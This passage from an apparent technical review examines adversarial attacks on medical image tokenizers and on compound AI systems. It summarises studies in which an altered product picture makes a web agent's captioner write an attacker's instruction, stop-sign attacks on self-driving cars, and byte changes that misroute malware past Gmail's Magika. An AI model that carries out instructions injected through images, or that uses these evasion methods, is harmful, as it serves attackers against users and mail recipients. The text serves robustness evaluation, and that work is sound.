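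Two of the four tokenizers, UniTok and MedITok, use several codebooks. LlamaGen VQ-16 has a single codebook, and FSQ has none, because it rounds each number at fixed thresholds. Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025) created MedITok by starting from UniTok's encoder weights and training further on more than 33 million medical images (*Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding*).

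Both attacks change only the input image. The supervised attack uses the correct diagnosis and computes its loss on the classifier that follows the decoder. The label-free attack uses only the tokenizer's weights and pushes each vector past the nearest boundary.

The study scores diagnoses by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means every healthy image scores higher than every diseased one. The table gives averages over the three kinds of image at 2/255.

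| Tokenizer | Reconstruction: no attack | Reconstruction: supervised | Reconstruction: label-free | Token path: no attack | Token path: supervised | Token path: label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

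For MedITok, the supervised attack reverses every diagnosis on the reconstruction path and does moderate damage on the token path. The label-free attack does more damage on the token path than on the reconstruction path. Its AUC of 0.239 is also well below chance, although it uses no diagnoses. Moving a diseased image's vectors as far as possible from their starting point may tend to move them towards the healthy side, and vice versa.

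The main text measures the budget on a scale from −1 to 1, where 2/255 is one step in pixel value in an ordinary image file, but the appendix refers to a "pixel convention". The figures may therefore not be on the same scale as those of Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

### Is the token path robust to supervised attacks?

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer "fails in opposite ways" depending on how a system uses its output, which they call path-dependence. Their results support only part of that claim. They show that an attack that destroys one path may leave the other usable, so a good score on one path is no evidence about the other.

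The supervised attack took its loss from the classifier on the reconstruction path, and nothing in that loss rewarded a wrong answer on the token path. The AUC of 0.744 therefore measures how well an attack on one classifier carries over to another, and does not show that the token path resists supervised attacks. Testing that would require a supervised attack through the token-path classifier, which neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes.

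Other evidence suggests that the token path would fail an end-to-end test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran end-to-end attacks on UniTok with a classifier that used its tokens directly. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy fell to 0.0% on all three sets of photographs. The classifier and pictures differ from those in the medical study, and the budget may too, but it would be surprising if a simple classifier on medical tokens withstood a similar attack.

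They also found the reverse of the medical pattern. At 8/255, a supervised attack on the token path made UniTok's classifier choose the attacker's label, yet the pictures decoded from the same tokens still looked like the originals and received the right label. Only a few example pictures support this, but together the two studies suggest that a supervised attack mainly damages the path its loss runs through.

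The reconstruction path's robustness to the label-free attack depends on the budget. With MedITok at 8/255, the path's AUC falls to 0.626 for X-rays and 0.607 for skin lesions, and stays high only for retinal images, at 0.880. The supervised attack had already shown that harmful images exist at 2/255. Both paths are therefore fragile, and each attack reveals only some of the failures.

An evaluator whose product uses both paths should run at least three attacks, a supervised one through each path and a label-free one, and score every altered image on both paths. Skipping the supervised attacks would be risky even if outsiders can't see the product's classifier, because an attacker could train a similar one on public scans.

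Loughzali and colleagues also conclude that medical training did not improve robustness, because MedITok had the best clean token-path score but degraded most under the label-free attack. Their result is a fair warning against assuming that a specialised model is safer. However, they compare only two tokenizers, one of which started from the other's weights, and both fall to 0.000 on the reconstruction path under the supervised attack.

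### Six defences

Loughzali and colleagues tried six defences. Pixel noise adds random noise to the image. Quantisation smoothing adds noise at the rounding step, repeats the rounding several times and takes a majority vote. Encoder training teaches the encoder to give attacked and clean images the same code, while decoder training teaches the decoder to produce plausible pictures from attacked codes. Of the other two, one combines encoder training with smoothing and the other combines it with decoder training.

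The first two numeric columns give MedITok's AUC under the label-free attack at 8/255. The last column gives the reconstruction path's AUC when the attack uses a loss on the diagnosis.

| Defence | Reconstruction path, label-free | Token path, label-free | Reconstruction path, loss on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 | 0.104 | 0.000 (at 2/255) |
| Pixel noise | 0.889 | 0.828 | Not reported |
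| Quantisation smoothing | 0.719 | 0.105 | 0.000 |
| Encoder training | 0.720 | 0.125 | About 0.000 |
| Decoder training | 0.869 | 0.104 | About 0.000 |
| Encoder and decoder training | 0.870 | 0.125 | About 0.000 |

Adding smoothing to encoder training changed the token-path AUC by less than 0.013. Pixel noise looks best by far for MedITok and UniTok, but it did almost nothing for the other two tokenizers. It is also the only defence without results from an adaptive attack. The adaptive attacks covered only the reconstruction path, so nobody has shown that any of these defences protects the token path against an attacker who knows about the defence.

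The three defences with a trained encoder or decoder failed under an adaptive attack that used the straight-through estimator and replaced a loss on the tokenizer's geometry with one on the diagnosis. Loughzali and colleagues take this as proof that the earlier gains came from hiding the gradient. They may be right, but the change of loss could also explain the failure, because the training may have taught the tokenizer to resist attacks on its geometry but not attacks on the diagnosis.

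The failure of encoder training here is also weak evidence against the hardening method of Bhagwatkar and colleagues. The medical version was trained on stored attacks against 128 images, while theirs used all of ImageNet and computed new attacks throughout training.

Quantisation smoothing's mathematical guarantee covers changes to the encoder's output, where the method adds noise, but not changes to pixels. The guarantee is also only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. On two of the image sets, the method certified at least 98% of FSQ's answers, while accuracy was exactly 50%.

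### Which internal measures predict harm?

Two quantities inside the tokenizer are easy to measure during an attack. Token flip rate is the share of tokens that change, and displacement is the distance the vectors move before rounding. To separate their effects, Loughzali and colleagues built a control attack with the same loss as the label-free attack, except that it stops rewarding movement once a token has flipped.

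On the three tokenizers with learned codebooks, both attacks changed 96% to 99.3% of tokens at 2/255. The table shows how far the attacks moved the vectors and how they affected the token path.

| Tokenizer | Displacement, control | Displacement, full attack | AUC, control | AUC, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 21.6 | 50.2 | 0.868 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 11.3 | 22.8 | 0.886 | 0.721 |
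| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 35.9 | 75.3 | 0.864 | 0.836 |

MedITok's flip rates are nearly identical under the two attacks, but its AUC is 0.868 under the control attack and 0.239 under the full attack. This fits the example with closely spaced codes, because the control attack tends to leave each vector near its old position, while the full attack pushes it much further.

Loughzali and colleagues then ran the attacks on LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model that uses MedITok as its image encoder. They asked the model what kind of image it was given and which part of the body the image showed, and counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the attack.

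| Attack | Budget | Tokens flipped | Displacement | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full label-free attack | 2/255 | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% |
| Full label-free attack | 4/255 | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% |
| Full label-free attack | 8/255 | 100% | 71.3 | 1% |
| Control | 8/255 | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |
| Random change | 8/255 | 74.6% | Not reported | 98% |

Random noise flipped three-quarters of the tokens without affecting the answers. As the budget for the full attack increased, the number of flipped tokens barely rose, but displacement grew and the answers became far less accurate.

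On diagnostic questions, the full attack at 8/255 made LLaVA-Med report disease in all seven healthy retinas it had judged correctly and call all six malignant lesions benign. The opposite errors were less common, occurring in three of ten diseased retinas and two of ten benign lesions. The model may have lost most of the picture's content and given a default answer, which would also explain why it described both a chest X-ray and a retina as an abdomen. These counts show that dangerous errors are possible, but 20 images of each kind are too few to give a reliable rate. The researchers excluded the pneumonia question because the model answered "no" to every X-ray even without an attack.

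Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that flip rate, the share of tokens an attack changes, is a poor indicator of whether the attack succeeds. On the larger version of FuseLIP, with perturbations of up to 2/255, successful attacks changed an average of 122.8 of 128 tokens, and unsuccessful attacks changed 118.3.

In speech, some evidence points the other way. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that slight noise drastically changed the tokens of existing speech tokenizers even when the words remained perfectly clear. Its more stable tokenizer made speech language models more robust on several tasks. An earlier abstract of *Trade offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) said that token changes under attack "strongly correlate with transcription error", but the revised abstract no longer includes that claim.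 Larger attacks usually cause both more token changes and more transcription errors, so the two could correlate even if most token changes were harmless.

Displacement is the better guide, but only within one tokenizer and one type of attack. Displacement more than doubled for LlamaGen VQ-16 with little effect on diagnoses, possibly because the attack on that tokenizer omitted a normalisation step that its quantiser uses. The study doesn't report displacement for the supervised attack. That attack flipped fewer of MedITok's tokens than the control did (81.3% against 99.3%) but still reduced the reconstruction path's AUC to 0.000. A well-chosen direction can therefore matter more than the number of flips.

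Displacement can also increase without changing the token, because UniTok and MedITok choose codes by a vector's direction and not its length. A more relevant measure would be the distance between the old and new codebook entries, because the later stages receive those entries. The medical paper is also unclear about where the token-path classifier sits. Its methods section puts the classifier after the rounding, but its discussion of defences puts it before. If the second description is right, the token-path results show the effect of displacement on unrounded vectors and reveal little about tokens.

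An evaluator who reports flip rate should define it. With eight codebooks, a position might count as flipped when any of its eight codes changes. If each code changes independently 30% of the time, 94% of positions would count as flipped. A flip rate of zero shows that the altered image did not change the system's answer, provided the system has no randomness and its later stages receive only the tokens. No other flip rate is conclusive by itself. Even when the rate is zero for one altered image, another image within the same budget might still flip a token.

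## Systems made of several models

A changed token does harm only if a later stage acts on it, and some systems have many later stages. A web agent may caption a picture, choose an action and have another model check the result. A self-driving car detects a stop sign, tracks it from frame to frame, plans a stop and brakes. A later stage can block an earlier mistake, pass it on or amplify it, so one model's failure rate can be much higher or lower than the whole system's.

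Suppose the car's detector misses the sign in one frame. A tracker that retains the sign from earlier frames stops the error, but a planner that uses only the current frame passes it on. Errors can grow when the system's output affects its next input. For example, a small steering error slightly changes the camera's view of the road, which may make the next steering decision worse.

### The agent graph

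*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called Agent Robustness Evaluation for following an attack through an agent. It represents the agent as a graph with a node for each component, one for the environment, such as a web page, and one for the end of the task. An edge from one node to another means that the first node's output is an input to the second. The simplest agent has only a policy model, which chooses actions such as clicking a link. Other agents add a captioner before it or a checking model after it.

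Each output c that travels along an edge has an adversarial influence, AdvIn(c). This is the highest attack success rate that c could lead to if the attacker left all later components alone. A caption has an influence of 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 if not. The weight of an edge e is the average influence of the outputs it carries during the attack:

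λ(e) = E[ AdvIn(c) ]

In the paper's example, an attack makes 80% of captions adversarial, and the policy model follows half of those. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that followed every adversarial caption would serve the attacker in 80% of its actions. The edge leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.4, because 40% of its actions serve the attacker. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much of the attack the policy model blocks.

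An edge's weight depends only on the components before it, so an evaluator who swaps the policy model can keep the earlier weight of 0.8 and measure only the edges after the model. An edge that leads to a retry can weigh no more than the share of runs in which the retry happens. If a checking model accepts the first attempt in 40% of runs, the second attempt happens in the other 60%, so an edge that leads to it can weigh at most 0.6.

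Wu and colleagues describe adversarial influence as an upper bound, but it limits only what later components can do with the outputs already measured, so a better attack on the captioner could raise the 0.8. The definition also assumes that the attacker does not attack later components directly, which is often false when several models receive the same picture.

### Hijacking a web agent with one picture

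The experiments use 200 tasks on working copies of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user, such as a seller, who can change either some text in a listing or a single picture. Each pixel value in the picture can change by at most 16/256, and the picture covers less than 5% of the page. The attacker might want the agent to put a product in the basket or report the wrong colour.

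Wu and colleagues chose tasks that their best agent could solve without an attack. They started each run on the page with the altered picture or text, which an agent that browses freely may never open. Their attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent then achieved the attacker's goal.

Many agents use a small open captioner to describe pictures to the policy model. One attack altered the picture until the captioner wrote the attacker's text, which could be a full instruction. This worked on 92% of captions, but an agent built on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks, so the policy model blocked about two thirds of the adversarial captions. With the older GPT-4V, the success rate was 67%, the highest in the study. Both models are out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they show how much the outcome can depend on a component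 that the attack did not directly target.

If the agent has no open captioner, the attacker can optimise the picture on several CLIP encoders and hope that it also fools the hidden model. This attack succeeded in 10% of tasks when GPT-4o saw only the screenshot. When GPT-4o first captioned each picture separately, a step that developers add to improve the agent, 38% of the captions were adversarial and the success rate rose to 19%. The size of the picture within the screenshot probably explains part of the increase. In a separate test with other text present, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with a 128-pixel picture in a 2,048-pixel image, and 38% with a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel image.

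### When a second model checks the first

Wu and colleagues also test two agents in which another model judges the policy model's work. In the reflexion agent, an evaluator model accepts or rejects an attempt after reading its record. If it rejects the attempt, it writes a comment and the policy model tries once more. In the tree search agent, the policy model proposes up to three actions at each step, and a value function scores them so the agent can choose one.

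The table gives the attack success rate for agents built on GPT-4o. The same agent without a judging model has a rate of 31%.

| Agent and judging model | Only the policy model attacked | Only the judging model attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, with an evaluator model | 25% | 8% | 36% |
| Tree search, with a value function | 26% | 8% | 38% |

A judging model makes the agent safer when its input is clean, but less safe than having no judge when the attacker also reaches it. The paper's abstract gives relative increases of 15% for reflexion and 20% for tree search, but its introduction gives 20% for reflexion. The results support the abstract, with relative increases of about 16% for reflexion (from 31% to 36%) and about 23% for tree search (from 31% to 38%).

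Attacking the evaluator model as well as the policy model did more harm to the reflexion agent, mostly through retries. With a clean evaluator model, the agent finished with an adversarial first attempt in 18% of tasks, and second attempts added 7 percentage points. When the attack reached both models, the figures were 21% and 15 points. The attacked evaluator model had rejected some good attempts and written comments that steered the policy model towards the attacker's goal.

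The researchers attacked a component by giving it the caption from the attacked captioner, and protected it by giving it a clean caption. If both models in a real agent use the same captioner, one altered picture attacks both, so 36% is the more relevant figure. A developer would have to give the evaluator model a separate, trustworthy source to get the 25% figure instead. The increases are small, at 10 and 14 tasks out of 200, and may be partly due to chance. But the researchers did not optimise the picture specifically to fool the judging models, and an attacker who did might achieve more.

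Defences have the same problem. In one consistency check, GPT-4o captions each picture again and overrides any text that disagrees. This reduced the success of the captioner attack to almost zero. But the attack on CLIP had made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions adversarial, so Wu and colleagues warn that an agent with this check could still fail in up to 38% of tasks.

### Testing the detector or testing the car

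Most research on attacks and defences for self-driving cars has tested only individual components. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, surveyed 53 papers. Of the 63 entries they counted, 90.5% included a test of a component, 25.4% included a test of how the car drove, and 74.6% tested only a component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4% tested how the car drove. By comparison, related surveys reported system-level tests in 100% of attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition.

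According to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), studies often assume an attacker who knows everything about the image model but nothing about the rest of the car. They also assume that the model's error will carry through to the car's behavior.

Shen and colleagues tested whether attacks that fool a car's stop-sign detector also make the car run the sign. They ran three published attacks in a simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. All three were highly effective against the detector, but two never made the car run the sign, and the third succeeded only at 10 miles per hour.

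In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then removed detections at the same rates in a driving simulator that included tracking, planning and control. In the table, RP2, SIB and FTE are earlier attacks, and the other names are detectors.

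| Attack and detector | Average rate of missed detections | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. Ten runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

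### Why the car still stopped

A tracker deletes an object only after the detector has missed it for several frames in a row. The settings that Wang and colleagues list range from 5 frames to 40. If the detector misses each frame independently, the chance of a long run of misses grows very steeply with the miss rate:

| Chance of a miss in each frame | Six given frames all missed | Forty given frames all missed |
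|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Less than one in a million |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

An attack that looks strong on the detector can therefore have almost no effect on the car. But the simulator dropped detections at random within each range of distances, and real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a bad angle or a reflection lasts for many frames. Long runs of misses may be more common on a road than in the simulator, so the 0% figures may be somewhat too low.

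The timing of the misses also matters. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under the SIB attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker had the sign in memory before the car had to brake.

The way the component test was scored also exaggerates the gap. The average miss rate gives equal weight to every range of distances, including those at which the detector misses even an unaltered sign. YOLOv2 detected nothing beyond 20 metres even without an attack. Its average miss rate on the clean sign works out to 66.4%, so the RP2 attack raised it by only about 5 percentage points, to 71.2%. An attack success rate that counted only signs the detector would otherwise have detected would have been far lower.

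Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion. At constant speed, a sign is small in most frames and large in only a few. The frequency of a size s, in pixels, is proportional to 1/s², so a sign appears 30 pixels wide about four times as often as it appears 60 pixels wide. Earlier attacks trained on all sizes equally. The new attacks train on sizes at their real frequencies and leave out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. The table shows the miss rates and violations before and after the change. The critical distances are those at which a missed detection can still affect whether the car stops.

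| Attack and detector | Average miss rate | Miss rate at critical distances | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% at 25 mph, 0% → 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% at 25 mph, 0% → 80% at 30 mph, 0% → 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% figure required a further adjustment to the loss. For RP2, correcting the sizes alone raised the average miss rate from 71.2% to 74.2%, but violations rose from 0% to 90%. The average miss rate alone would therefore barely distinguish the harmless attack from the dangerous one.

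According to the abstract, none of the earlier attacks affected the driving, but the paper's later experiments show that this holds only for stop signs under the first set of conditions. At 35 miles per hour with gentle braking, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. With hard braking, the rate was 0% for both settings. Gentle braking from that speed takes about 36 metres, so the car has to react while the sign still looks small and is easy to miss. An older attack that prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, without any redesign. The fact that the car stopped in one configuration is therefore not a reason to dismiss the component-level result.

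An attacker can also target the tracker. *ControlLoc* (2024) hijacks it so that the car places another vehicle in the wrong position. In simulations of Baidu's Apollo driving software, this caused collisions or needless emergency stops in 81.3% of runs on average. The researchers injected tracker positions modelled on those seen in physical tests after a successful hijack, so the figure seems to measure how often a hijack causes a collision or needless stop more than how often a hijack succeeds.

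### Scoring a system that reacts to itself

A closed-loop test lets the car's actions change what it sees next, while an open-loop test feeds it fixed inputs. Recent work increasingly includes closed-loop tests. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) puts adversarial T-shirts on simulated pedestrians and first checks the detector's output, then whether the car changes its motion and comes to a complete stop. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap Wang and colleagues found as a main reason for running closed-loop tests on real hardware.

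*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacks vision-language-action models, multimodal agents that turn camera images and language directly into driving actions. Small early deviations can accumulate, but even runs without an attack differ from each other, so comparing an attacked run with the planned route would count ordinary drift as a successful attack. The study therefore subtracts the deviation of a run without an attack and counts a success only if the average excess stays above a threshold over an unbroken stretch of steps.

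For example, suppose an attack pushes the car 1 metre further off course than usual for 20 steps out of 100 and has no effect on the others. The extra deviation averages 0.2 metres over the whole run, which is below a threshold of 0.5 metres, but 1 metre over those 20 steps, which is above it. A single noisy step would not count, because the stretch being averaged has a minimum length.

The open-loop score in *ReasonBreak* instead counts an attack as successful if any of the perturbations tried meets the goal, so it can rise with the number of attempts. An evaluator shouldn't subtract one of these rates from the other to measure how much the loop blocks, because that comparison needs the same perturbations and number of attempts in both tests.

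### Misrouting a file in Gmail

The same gap appears outside multimodal AI. Gmail scans attachments for malware, and because the best scanners are slow, it first uses a small neural network called Magika to identify each file's type and send the file to the right scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tried to make Magika choose the wrong scanner.

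Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Since its weights were public and identical to those used in Gmail, the attackers could use gradients to choose which bytes to change. If the file didn't have to work afterwards, changing 5 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. When they changed only bytes that the file format leaves free, such as comments, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90% across seven common file types.

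This result is for one component, so it doesn't mean that 90% of altered malware gets through Gmail. A misrouted file still has to pass the other checks. Gmail blocks some file extensions, and it appears to send files named as PDFs straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would classify them.

Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the whole pipeline only once. They took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, removed its extension and altered it to fool both Magika and traditional file-type tools. Gmail delivered it to a second account that they controlled. This proves that the full attack is possible, but a single success can't establish how often it would work. To estimate the success rate, an evaluator would have to send many malicious files without their extensions, each once with the altered bytes and once with the original bytes. The copies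 with the original bytes would show how many files would have got through even if Magika had identified them correctly.

Removing the extension also has a drawback for the attacker, because the victim's computer may fail to open the file. The altered PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

Google has since changed the model in Gmail so that the input is scrambled with a secret key before the network processes it. In a test that again covered only Magika, a well-resourced attacker without the key had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

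### Attackers who know more of the system

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-level detector so that they could vary how much an attacker knows. The first level checks a program for signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. The second, the static model, examines the file without running it. The third, the dynamic model, analyzes how the program behaves in an emulator.

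The attacks started from 700 malware samples and added harmless content, such as sections copied from ordinary programs, without changing what the malware does. In the standard version of the detector, the share of attacks that the signatures stopped depended on whether the attacker knew the signatures:

| What the attacker knows | Attacks stopped by the signatures |
|---|---|
| Neither of the first two levels | About 75% |
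| The signatures | About 25% |
| The static model | About 75% |
| The signatures and the static model | About 25% |

Some of the copied content happened to match a signature. An attacker who knew the signatures could choose content that didn't. Knowing only the static model let the attacker design a file that the model would pass, but it didn't help the attacker avoid the signatures.

The share of attacks that fooled both the attacker's practice target and the complete detector rose with each of the four cases in the order shown. An evaluator who gives the attacker access to only one level may therefore conclude that the whole system is protected when that protection depends on a secret. Vendors often store signatures on the customer's computer, where an attacker can extract them.

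Robustness also depends on how the levels are connected. The standard version runs every program in the emulator unless an earlier level has flagged it as malware, which takes at least 4 seconds per file on average. Faster versions let the static model clear programs it classifies as safe and send only uncertain cases to the emulator. The version that was fastest to train still caught about 96% of ordinary malware, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs. However, an attack file that fooled its static model could often skip the emulator. Its dynamic model had also been trained on far fewer examples and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

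Attacks can do damage even when the detector catches them. A file that passes the first two levels forces the system to run the emulator, and Ponte and colleagues suggest that attackers might exploit this to overload the service. An evaluation that records only wrong verdicts would miss the resulting delays.

The attacks were never optimised against the full detector's final verdict, because each attempt would have had to wait for the emulator. None targeted the dynamic model either, for lack of maintained tools. The measured robustness is therefore an upper bound, and the ranking of the versions could change under a direct attack.

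### Testing the parts, the combination and the outcome

These studies suggest an order of work for an evaluator who has already fixed the claim and the attacker's access:

1. Draw the graph, including trackers, fixed rules, retries and memory. Mark every component that receives data the attacker can influence, and note which components share an input.
2. Attack each marked component alone while the others receive clean data. Record how many adversarial outputs enter and leave every later component.
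3. Attack all the marked components together, using one input if they share it.
4. Let the complete system run to the end and score the outcome that matters, such as a purchase, a collision or a delivered file. Run it without an attack as well, to measure ordinary failures.
5. Repeat the last two steps with other realistic settings, such as a different speed, tracker or number of retries.

A component that withstands its own attack in the second step still belongs in the third. The joint attack needs a loss that fits the way the components combine. Suppose the invoice assistant answers only when two models agree on the total. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how strongly each model prefers the attacker's total to the correct one, with positive values meaning that it chooses the wrong total. The attacker then has to solve

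maximise over δ: min( m₁(x + δ), m₂(x + δ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

To fool both models, an attack should maximise the smaller of their two scores rather than the sum. An image with scores of 10 and −1 has a higher sum than one with scores of 2 and 2, but only the second image fools both models. If a mistake by either model were enough to cause harm, the attack should maximise the larger score.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. Four exposed components can be attacked in 15 combinations, but the evaluator can learn most of what a developer needs from nine of them, by attacking each component alone, all four together, and every group of three. Leaving one component out of the attack shows how much more robust the system would be if the developer protected that component's input.

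For the reflexion agent, Wu and colleagues' results imply that giving the evaluator model clean input lowers the joint attack's success rate by 11 percentage points, while giving the policy model clean input lowers it by 28. Cleaning the policy model's input also helps more in the tree search agent. A developer who can secure only one of the two inputs should therefore choose the policy model's, even though adding the judging model made the agent less safe.
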